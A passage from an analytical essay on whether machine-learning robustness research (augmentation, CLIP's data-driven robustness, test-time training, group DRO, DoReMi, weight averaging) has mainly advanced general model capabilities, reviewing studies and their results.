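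In the NICO Challenge, entrants had to train systems to recognise objects in unfamiliar settings without using pretrained weights. *SimpleDG* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes the entry that came second in both tracks, compared ERM with seven specialised algorithms under the same augmentation. ERM scored 70.1%, and the others scored between 68.3% and 69.5%. With a larger network, stronger augmentation raised accuracy on the competition's test from 81.2% to 85.6%. Training at higher resolution and averaging several networks then raised it to 87.9%.

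Lv and colleagues also tried pretrained models outside the competition. A vision transformer scored 30% when trained from scratch and 87% when they fine-tuned a pretrained version. Pretraining therefore added 57 points, while the choice between the eight algorithms changed accuracy by less than two. That gain is larger than usual because vision transformers do especially badly when trained only on small datasets, but even a much smaller gain would exceed the difference between the algorithms.

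### Shifts from practice and the success of augmentation

Robustness algorithms also brought little improvement on WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, IRM and group distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight to groups with high error. None of the three improved on ERM except on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language about different demographic groups. That dataset may suit these methods better because every group appears in training, so the algorithm doesn't have to generalize to an unseen source. On the other datasets, models still performed much worse on new data than on familiar data.

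Koh and colleagues chose ten datasets in which real shifts substantially reduced accuracy, and left out others in which they did not, including driving scenes from new locations and some product-review data from later years. WILDS therefore shows that existing algorithms often fail to fix serious drops in accuracy, but it does not measure how common such drops are.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) gave the algorithms some information about the new source by adding unlabelled data, which is often cheap to collect. Many methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data alone. The only clear successes were on tumour slides and satellite pictures, and the successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation. Augmentation was harder to use for text and molecules, because researchers have fewer good ways to alter those examples without changing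 their meaning. Further pretraining on unlabelled text didn't help either.

Augmentation is the clearest case in which targeted work helped. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain it as removing features. If a developer randomly changes the colours of training pictures, colour no longer predicts the answer, and the model has to use something else. This works when the changes remove the cue that will mislead the model later, so the developer has to know or guess what will vary. For example, Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved accuracy on photographs with real blur.

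AugMix and DeepAugment are more elaborate versions. AugMix applies several random chains of changes to a picture and blends the results, while DeepAugment distorts pictures by running them through an image-processing network with deliberately altered weights. Their inventors wanted classifiers to cope with corruptions that were absent from training. AugMix weights were useful in ERM++, which suggests that the benefit can extend to other shifts, but they may have been better simply because the older weights came from a basic, outdated training procedure.

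Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite earlier work in which strong augmentation improved accuracy on new data without affecting accuracy on familiar data. This gain supports premise 2 because it came from a targeted method, but it counts against premise 3 because ordinary accuracy did not improve. However, augmentation is also standard in image training, and a developer who wants only a better classifier for familiar pictures has good reason to use it. Some changes to the training pictures will improve accuracy on both familiar and new data.

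### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP improved robustness to several natural shifts more than any of these algorithms did. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. Training adjusts an image network and a text network so that each picture's numerical representation is close to its own caption's and far from other captions'. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest.

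Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on the recreated ImageNet test, but CLIP loses only about 6. CLIP therefore has high effective robustness: its accuracy on new data is higher than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that, despite years of research, no earlier algorithm had improved robustness on that test or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

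CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness. They ruled out training set size because, as earlier studies had found, more data from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

Researchers tested the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures. They trained one group of models on these pictures with the text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both groups were about equally accurate under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

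Fang and colleagues next tested whether a model could match CLIP with almost no help from language. They used about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, a more varied collection than ImageNet. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier. To get labels, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, which produced labels for only 11% of the pictures. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

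The phrases used for classification did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments, some phrases seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate overall. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Several other methods that learn by comparing pictures gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the distribution of its training pictures. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied, unlabelled pictures.

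The experiments are convincing about captions on the datasets tested, but less convincing about what makes training data good. ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways besides diversity, and Fang and colleagues did not vary diversity on its own. Their models were also much weaker than OpenAI's. The one trained on ImageNet pictures with full captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the comparison might come out differently with more accurate models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

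If the conclusion is right, more pictures from the same source only move a model along the usual line, but pictures from a more varied source can lift it above the line. In practice, scaling usually increases both size and variety, because developers who want hundreds of millions of pictures have to collect them from many places. This also makes CLIP's effective robustness hard to classify. It is separate from ImageNet accuracy, but a model that handles drawings, odd viewpoints and photographs about equally well is more generally capable in the ordinary sense.

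CLIP is strong evidence against premise 2. OpenAI trained it on broad data to be a general vision model, and it became robust to distribution shifts on which years of work on robustness algorithms had made little progress. The method did not come from robustness researchers, although they had supplied the tests used to detect the improvement.

Robustness algorithms may still be needed to preserve the robustness that broad pretraining provides. A study by Andreassen and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as a model is fine-tuned for a particular task, so plain fine-tuning can undo part of what pretraining provided. Several of the changes in ERM++ address this by keeping the network close to its pretrained weights.

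### From robustness research to open datasets

Fang and colleagues ended their paper by encouraging researchers to put more effort into designing datasets, and several people from this line of work did so. For example, Ludwig Schmidt, who co-wrote the studies of the recreated ImageNet test, of accuracy on the line and of CLIP's robustness, helped build three public resources for training general models. LAION-5B (2022) is a collection of more than five billion links to captioned web pictures. DataComp (2023) is a benchmark in which entrants compete to select the best training data from captioned pictures, using a fixed training procedure. DataComp-LM (2024) applies the same idea to the text used to train language models.

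Studies of why models fail on new data pointed to the training data, and people who did those studies then worked on data for general-purpose training. Better training data can improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks as well as its robustness, so any benefit would come with a large capabilities externality. This supports premise 2 better than IRM or the other special algorithms do.

But an overlap in people doesn't prove that robustness research led to these datasets. OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, which gave outside researchers a good reason to build a public substitute whether or not they cared about distribution shift. OpenAI had also assembled its 400 million pictures before Fang and colleagues explained why the pictures helped. The public datasets probably helped universities and smaller companies more than developers who could already collect their own data.

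By the standard Hendrycks and Mazeika applied to pretraining, building these datasets is capability research and doesn't count towards premise 2, even when robustness researchers do it. The field arguably deserves some credit for the idea that data matters more than the training algorithm, but it is hard to say how much longer developers would have taken to reach that view without robustness research.

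## Robustness methods that became general training methods

Researchers developed test-time training, group distributionally robust optimization and the averaging of fine-tuned models to keep classifiers accurate on unfamiliar or rare inputs. Others later used these methods to improve general-purpose models. These cases are the best support for premise 2, but only to the extent that the later uses depended on the robustness work.

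### Test-time training on single images

Most robustness methods try to prepare a model for a shift before it happens. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead adjust the model after it receives the unfamiliar input. Because a new picture comes without a label, they use a self-supervised task, for which a program can generate the right answers. The program rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model has to predict the rotation.

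1. The network's early layers feed two branches. One branch names the object and the other predicts the rotation.
2. Both branches and the shared layers train together on ordinary labelled pictures.
3. When a test picture arrives, the program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotates them, and takes ten small training steps to improve the rotation predictions. These steps change the shared layers.
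4. The model names the object using the changed layers. The program then discards the changes before the next picture.

An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the changes, so it gradually adapts to a stream of, say, foggy pictures.

It isn't obvious that practice at rotation should help a model recognise a dog. Let $\ell_m$ be the error on the main task, $\ell_s$ the error on the rotation task, and $\theta$ the shared weights. One training step of size $\eta$ on the rotation task changes the main error by approximately

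$$\ell_m(\theta') - \ell_m(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell_m(\theta),\, \nabla \ell_s(\theta)\big\rangle$$

The main error therefore falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that a change that helps with rotation also helps with recognition. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex errors. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, but across 75 sets of corrupted pictures, the inner product of the two gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement. The method brought no gain on video frames of airplanes, because most of them had black margins that revealed the rotation.

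The results on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures, and on its recreated test set were as follows:

| Method | Error on the original test | Error on the recreated test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| Training on both tasks, no change at test time | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Test-time training | about 7.9% | 15.9% |

Compared with ordinary training, the full method gained about 1 point on the original test and 1.5 on the recreated one. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to these two tests has a slope of 1.69, so a 1-point gain on the original would normally come with about 1.7 points on the recreated test. By that standard, the method made the model better in general but not more robust, although differences this small could be due to chance. On heavily corrupted pictures, by contrast, the online version reduced error by more than 24 points for three kinds of noise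 and by 38 points for pixelated pictures, while error on clean pictures fell by only 0.7 points. The researchers also tested an adversarial training method, which roughly doubled the error on clean pictures.

### Reuse on ARC puzzles

*On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "surround every red square with yellow corners", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions are of little use.

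Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, adapted test-time training to language models that read the grids as text. Unlike a single test picture, a puzzle comes with solved examples, so they could train on real answers instead of rotations. With three solved pairs, for instance, they hid the output of one pair and trained the model to predict it from the other two, then did the same for each of the others. They expanded this small training set to as many as 250 examples per puzzle by reordering the pairs, rotating and flipping the grids, and swapping colours. The training changed only a small set of added weights, with a separate set for each puzzle. The model then solved several transformed versions of the puzzle, and they selected among its answers by vote.

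The method raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public validation puzzles, though some of the increase may come from the voting rather than the training. A smaller model's accuracy on 80 of the puzzles rose from 5% to 29%, but it solved fewer than half as many when the researchers left out the rotations, flips and colour swaps. So the method is partly a way to teach the model which changes don't matter in this kind of puzzle, as data augmentation does for photographs.

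Akyürek and colleagues got a smaller but more general gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied language and reasoning tasks. Given ten solved examples per task, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% when it only read the examples and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points and two got worse by at least that much. On one of those two, evaluating logical expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because the task requires step-by-step calculation. A 7.3-point gain across such different tasks is an improvement in general capability by most definitions, though the user has to supply solved examples and train the model for each task.

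The approach soon became common. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on that year's competition, called test-time training a dominant approach among entries that used language models. Other approaches also scored well. Akyürek and colleagues list 82.8% for o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, and about 62% for the best combination that used their method.

There is also good evidence that ARC competitors didn't need the 2024 paper. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes nearly the same procedure of hiding one solved pair, altering the puzzle and training briefly before answering. An early version of the procedure won the 2023 ARCathon, an ARC competition. Cole and Osman report that voting multiplied accuracy on the hidden puzzles by about 2.6 and that test-time training multiplied it by a further factor of about 3. They say they used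 this approach because deep learning owes its success to combining a network with a training algorithm, so both should be available when a new puzzle arrives. They write that their procedure "can be seen as a form of test-time training", which doesn't establish whether the image research gave them the idea.

Even the image research had predecessors outside robustness. Sun and colleagues cite as a key inspiration a 2018 method that sharpened a picture by training on a shrunken copy of it. They also mention a 2011 face detector that used the easy faces in a photograph to find the harder ones. Akyürek and colleagues trace the general idea of fitting a model to the case at hand back to 1992 work on "local learning". In their robustness paper, Sun and colleagues gave the idea a name, a simple recipe for deep networks and some theory. Those probably helped it spread, but someone working on puzzles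 that come with a few solved examples had an obvious reason to try training on those examples.

### Reuse for long documents

Language models mostly handle long texts through attention, which compares each new piece of text with every earlier piece and so becomes more expensive as the text grows. Another possibility is to store what the model has read in a small set of weights and update them along the way:

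$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1};\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest piece of text, and $\ell$ measures how poorly the weights $W$ reproduce or predict it. The weights stay the same size however long the text is, so the computation needed to read each new piece doesn't grow. Researchers also call this test-time training, although Akyürek and colleagues describe it as related to but distinct from their own use of the term. Its purpose is memory, and the text doesn't have to be unfamiliar.

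*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applied the idea to models with 3 billion parameters. As these models read, they keep training to predict the next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), and their original training prepared them to learn this way. Their predictions improved with longer context in the same way as those of a model with full attention, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other designs that avoid full attention, fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, the new model was 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention.

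The version of test-time training used on single pictures would be far too slow for long texts. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one training step for all of a model's weights on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The paper's method instead changes only the part of the attention mechanism that determines what to look for, so the model can reuse its stored record of the text. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) update one existing matrix in each of a model's standard blocks, which lets developers add the method to a finished model without training a new one. They also replace the usual goal of reconstructing the input with one closer to predicting the next token.

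*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested a new version of these designs in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The new version was about as good as earlier ones at predicting text and better at retrieving facts from it. It could still find a hidden password more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those it had trained on. This is robustness to a shift in length, so the method has to some extent returned to its original purpose. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a more ordinary motive: existing models often fail to use information well within the length of text they can accept.

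All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Feng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that poor compatibility with existing designs and heavy computing requirements still limited the approach. It is therefore promising as a general method but not yet established.

The robustness work was probably not necessary for this development either. *Select-TTT* (2026), a paper in the same line, dates "fast weights", which a network updates as it runs and uses as memory, to the early 1990s. Researchers later revived them in designs called linear transformers, without any particular interest in distribution shift. However, Yu Sun, who led the original study of test-time training on images, was also the first author of a 2024 paper on layers of this type. His earlier work may well have made the development happen sooner, but researchers who wanted more efficient memory for language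 models were already close to it.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Test-time training began with unfamiliar pictures, but group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) deals with groups that are rare in the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, so that waterbirds usually appeared on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a classifier can misclassify all 56 and still have excellent average accuracy.

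Group DRO minimizes the worst-group error described earlier, written here with a weight $q_g$ and an average error $L_g(\theta)$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The inner step puts all the weight $q$ on the worst group. Moving all the weight from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually. After each batch, they multiply a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and train the model with those weights.

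In an invented example, a model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its data comes from two groups. Group A makes up 90% of the data and has error $\theta^2$. Group B makes up the other 10% and has error $(1-\theta)^2$. Ordinary training minimizes $0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(1-\theta)^2$, which gives $\theta = 0.1$. Group A's error is then 0.01 and group B's is 0.81.

Suppose group DRO starts from this model with weights of 0.5 each and $\eta = 1$. Group B's new weight is

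$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.81}}{0.5\,e^{0.01} + 0.5\,e^{0.81}} \approx 0.69$$

Training now strongly favors reducing group B's error, so $\theta$ rises. If the steps are small enough, the process settles at $\theta = 0.5$, where both groups have an error of 0.25. The worst error has fallen from 0.81 to 0.25, but the average error over the whole population has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, so in this example robustness comes with worse performance on ordinary data.

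Group DRO at first hardly worked with large networks. Such networks can fit every training example, which brings the training error close to zero for every group and leaves no worst group to improve. When identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group, blond men. The researchers got good results only when they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy after they tuned each method. "Rare groups upweighted" is a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often.

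| Task | Average: ordinary training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary training | Worst group: rare groups upweighted | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This is strong evidence against premise 3, since the method made models much more robust and slightly less capable by the usual measure. Simple upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. Both methods require a group label for each training example, so neither helps with a spurious feature that nobody has noticed.

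### DoReMi and the choice of pretraining text

Language models' training data also falls into groups, because the text comes from sources such as web pages, books, Wikipedia and computer code. Developers have to choose how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to make this choice in *DoReMi*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Percy Liang, had also co-written the group DRO paper.

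1. They trained a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture of sources.
2. They trained a second model of the same size with group DRO, treating each source as a group, and recorded the weights $\alpha_i$ that the method gave to the sources during training.
3. They discarded the second model and kept the average of those weights.
4. They trained a much larger model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

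They couldn't use the plain error, because some text is hard for any model to predict. A source full of random serial numbers would always be the worst group, and more training on it would be a waste. They therefore used the excess error over the reference model:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \big[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Suppose the second model has an error of 3.0 on one source and 2.0 on another, and the reference model's errors are 2.95 and 1.5. The first source has the higher error, but it exceeds the reference model's error by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the second. The second source gets more weight because the reference model's lower error shows that the second model can still improve there.

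Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while that of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average across five question-answering and word-prediction tasks. It took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as a full training run of the large one, so including them, total computation fell by a factor of about 2.2 rather than the reported 2.6. The large model also predicted text better on all 22 sources, including those whose share had fallen. Learning from some kinds of text evidently helped with the rest, whereas in the invented example, improving accuracy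 on one group meant giving up accuracy on another.

The work of Xie and colleagues is the clearest case of a capabilities externality from a robustness method. They borrowed their algorithm directly from group DRO, used another robustness paper's idea of subtracting a baseline, and made general training faster. They noted that developers might use the savings to build larger models, in which case energy use would not fall.

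But it is less clear that robustness was what helped. When the small models had 1 billion parameters, the one trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary model on all 22 sources. Yet a 1-billion-parameter model trained using the resulting source weights reached the ordinary model's accuracy more than twice as fast. Those weights favored a different source of web text from the weights obtained with the 280-million-parameter model, so there seem to be several good mixtures. Perhaps the default proportions of the Pile, which its creators had set by judgement, were easy to improve on.

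Tests on a second collection, the GLaM dataset, fit this reading. Developers at Google had already chosen proportions for its eight sources by checking how models did on particular tasks. DoReMi started from equal proportions and needed two rounds to match the accuracy of models trained on this mixture, ending with roughly similar proportions. But it didn't use the tasks or require the many training runs that such tuning can take. So developers could already get much the same result another way, and group DRO reduced the work involved. All these figures come from the method's own inventors and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much DoReMi would improve the mixtures developers use today.

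### Averaging a model with its earlier self

CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, is unusually robust, but fine-tuning it for a particular task undoes part of this. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that takes a few lines of code. They fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way and then averaged each weight in the network before and after:

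$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They called the method WiSE-FT. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the results for a large version of CLIP on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, which included sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions, were as follows:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
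| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of the others on both measures. This is surprising because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights, and the average of two networks trained from different random starting points usually does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and doesn't move far, so every weighted average of the two models stays accurate. The two models also make different mistakes. In a simpler version of the experiment, the original model was more confident on the shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better on each.

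Averaging also made the choice between fine-tuning runs much less important. Two runs with different step sizes could differ by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet couldn't tell which model to keep.

WiSE-FT added 0.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and 8.3 on the shifted tests. On the recreated ImageNet test alone it added 2.7 points, whereas by Recht and colleagues' line, a model that improves by 0.6 on the original would gain about 0.7. Most of the gain therefore did not come from higher ordinary accuracy, which counts against premise 3. But from the start, the method also raised ordinary accuracy as a side effect, by between 0.6 and 2.8 points over fine-tuning alone on seven ordinary image datasets.

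### Model soups and language models

About six months later, eight of the same eleven researchers used averaging mainly to raise ordinary accuracy. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on data held back from training, and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several versions instead. Averaging all of them can fail if some are poor, so their preferred recipe starts with the best version and tries adding the others from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if the average does at least as well on the held-back data. Suppose three versions score 80%, 79% and 74%. If averaging the first two produces a model that scores 81%, the second is kept, and the third is then left out if adding it lowers the score to 80.5%.

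The best of 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on the shifted tests, while their greedy average scored 81.0% and 50.8%. With a much larger model, averaging raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94%, a record at the time, and accuracy on the shifted tests from 84.68% to 85.02%. These improvements are small, but they require almost no extra computation, because developers had trained the extra versions anyway and the averaged model runs as fast as a single one. Averaging also helped with text classification.

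The method has since been used to train language models for reasoning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) credits WiSE-FT, notes its out-of-distribution purpose, and applies it to a different problem. As a model trains for longer on worked solutions, its first answer is right more often, but its answers also become less varied, so extra attempts help less. For example, two models might each get half of their first answers right on a pair of problems. Model A has an even chance on each problem, while model B always solves one and never the other. With two attempts per problem, A solves 75% on average and B still solves 50%.

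In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Variety matters because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Averaging the weights of early and late versions of a model kept much of the variety without making its first answers less accurate. Reinforcement learning then reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either version alone. The robustness method therefore improved a step that developers use to make models more capable. One of the models tested had only 2 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how large the benefit would be for a leading commercial model.

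Developers would very probably have started averaging weights without research on distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues describe averaging as a classical, decades-old idea in optimization, and a 2018 paper had already averaged copies of a network saved during training to improve ordinary accuracy. In their comparison, a running average of the weights during fine-tuning did as well as the best WiSE-FT models. They also mention Matena and Raffel, who were merging fine-tuned models to combine their skills and did not test them under distribution shift. The 2022 paper cites studies of neural-network training in general as its inspiration. Robustness research added the specific and useful finding that mixing the original weights back in preserves abilities that fine-tuning would erase. But anyone who noticed a fine-tuned language model losing its general skills would have had reason to look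 for something similar.

### The selection problem

Looking only at robustness methods that became general training methods leaves out the ones that failed. For example, most of the special algorithms in DomainBed did not beat ordinary training even at the task they were built for. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes how developers instead widened the training data in the hope that it would include whatever data the model was later given. Methods that few people adopted for robustness had little chance of becoming general training methods.

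A fairer history would take every robustness method from a single year and trace what became of each. Doing this for 2019 could change the picture, because the list would include IRM as well as test-time training and group DRO. IRM drew just as much attention but did not become a standard way to train general models. The list would also include dozens of less prominent algorithms.

A method's success at its original problem is also a poor predictor of whether it spreads. Group DRO helped on only one of the WILDS datasets, but it became useful for language models when Xie and colleagues discarded the robust model and kept the weights on the data sources. Those weights were a by-product its inventors had not been aiming for. Group DRO lowered average accuracy, so a safety researcher in 2019 could hardly have predicted its later value by checking whether it raised average accuracy.

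How much the selection problem matters depends on whether the case histories are used to judge the typical robustness method or the field's total effect. Suppose that 97 of 100 robustness methods do nothing for general capability and the other three each cut the cost of training by a tenth. It would be wrong to discourage a researcher from starting on a new method by pointing to those three, because the typical method doesn't affect general capability. But since developers could use the three in every model they train, the field's total effect on capability might still exceed its effect on safety. The case histories are weak evidence about the typical method. They are better evidence about the total, though their main weakness there is that each reuse could plausibly have come about without robustness research. DoReMi drew on that research most directly, and weight averaging probably least.

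The researchers had mostly ordinary reasons for doing this work. Sun and colleagues wanted image classifiers that stayed accurate on new data, and were funded by American government science and defence agencies and by Berkeley DeepDrive, a university centre for research on self-driving cars. Sagawa and colleagues were concerned about spurious features and unfairness to minority groups. Wortsman and colleagues wanted to adapt CLIP without losing its reliability, and Xie and colleagues wanted to make training cheaper.

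However, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for a good deal of AI safety research, funded the group DRO paper and was among the funders of *Model soups*. The grants don't show what the researchers hoped to achieve, but some money from a funder concerned about AI risk went to methods that later made general training cheaper or better, even though their developers gave no sign of working on catastrophic risks.

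## Shifts on which larger models still fail

The claim that robustness research mainly advances capability looks weaker if some failures persist at any model size, because work on them would achieve something that scaling doesn't. This section covers losses of competence, also called capability misgeneralization, in which a system gets more answers wrong after a shift.

Whether a larger model still fails after a shift depends on the comparison. Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time on familiar data and 40% of the time after a shift, while a much larger one scores 90% and 55%. Scaling has helped, because the larger model is more accurate after the shift and its drop is slightly smaller (35 points instead of 40). But it is still wrong 45% of the time after the shift, so a hospital deciding whether to use it would say it still fails. Some studies report a worse pattern, in which the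 drop grows with model size or the larger model makes more mistakes after the shift than the smaller one.

A failure that survives scaling doesn't necessarily count against the claim, either, since the cure may also make models better at ordinary tasks.

### When the right answer changes

Model size helps least when $P(y \mid x)$ changes, meaning that the same input has a different right answer. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in tabular data, such as census records from different American states. They found that changes in $P(y \mid x)$ were the most common kind, although most benchmarks had focused on changes in the inputs. Where $P(y \mid x)$ changed a lot, accuracy on familiar data also predicted accuracy on new data less well.

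Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people of a certain age, education and occupation earn more than $50,000 in one state, and 30% do in another. A model trained in the first state to predict whether someone earns that much is most accurate there if it answers "yes" for everyone in this group. In the second state, that answer is right only 30% of the time, while "no" would be right 70% of the time. A larger model trained on more records from the first state will estimate the 60% more precisely and still answer "yes". To do better, it needs some labelled records from the second state, or a variable such as local wages that explains the difference.

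The 2023 study tested conventional models for tabular data, such as ensembles of decision trees, not today's large language models. A language model trained on text about both states might have learned that wages differ between them. If so, its advantage would come from broader training data, which developers usually add as they make models larger.

### Backgrounds and world regions

CLIP handled several shifts that ordinary ImageNet classifiers had failed on, but *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) questioned how general this robustness was, because researchers had designed most of the tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. The paper introduced CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of each kind of animal against two backgrounds, one on which a CLIP model did well and one on which it did much worse, such as snow and grass for polar bears.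 CLIP models with different designs and training data shared these weaknesses, but ImageNet classifiers were much less affected.

The pictures were selected because a CLIP model did poorly on them, so the drop doesn't estimate how often CLIP fails in ordinary use. The study also found that larger CLIP models and cleaner training data reduced the problem. CounterAnimal is therefore evidence that broad training data introduces its own spurious features, but only weak evidence that scaling can't reduce them. The study mainly tested CLIP models, which are much less capable than 2026 systems that accept both images and text.

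Gaps in accuracy between world regions seem more persistent. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) tested a large collection of image models, up to and including CLIP, on photographs of household objects from around the world. Every model was noticeably more accurate on pictures from some regions than from others. The gap was wider for the best models than for the weakest, because accuracy had risen faster in the regions where it was already high. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative pictures closed most of the gap.

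Here the drop grew with capability, but so did accuracy in the worse-served regions. The remedy was also an ordinary one, a modest amount of data from the places the original collection had neglected. These results are three years old, so it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still have gaps this large.

### Physics models and the ShiftDamage measure

More recent evidence comes from models that forecast physical processes. In May 2026, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested five model designs meant to work across many kinds of physics, in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* Given five frames of a simulation, such as waves on a surface or two chemicals reacting, each model had to predict the next ten.

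The researchers varied two properties of the simulations: the complexity of the starting pattern and the amount of change between frames. For waves, training used patterns with two, three or four bumps, and the unfamiliar tests used one or five. The researchers varied the change between frames by skipping frames, keeping every second, third or fourth in training and either every frame or every fifth in the unfamiliar tests. Each property had five settings, which gave 25 test conditions, and training covered only three of them.

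To measure the effect of a shift, they divided a model's error in a test condition by its own average error in the three familiar conditions:

$$\text{ShiftDamage} = \frac{\text{error in the test condition}}{\text{average error in the familiar conditions}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's error is the same under the condition as under familiar ones, and 3 means that the error is three times as large. Chu and colleagues calculated this value separately for each model and each kind of physics.

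Errors depended strongly on what had shifted. The median ShiftDamage was 1.3 when only the starting pattern was unfamiliar and 1.9 when only the frame spacing was. For waves, unfamiliar spacing multiplied the error by about nine for most starting patterns. For some other processes, certain unfamiliar conditions were easier than the familiar ones. Averaging over all 25 conditions would hide these differences.

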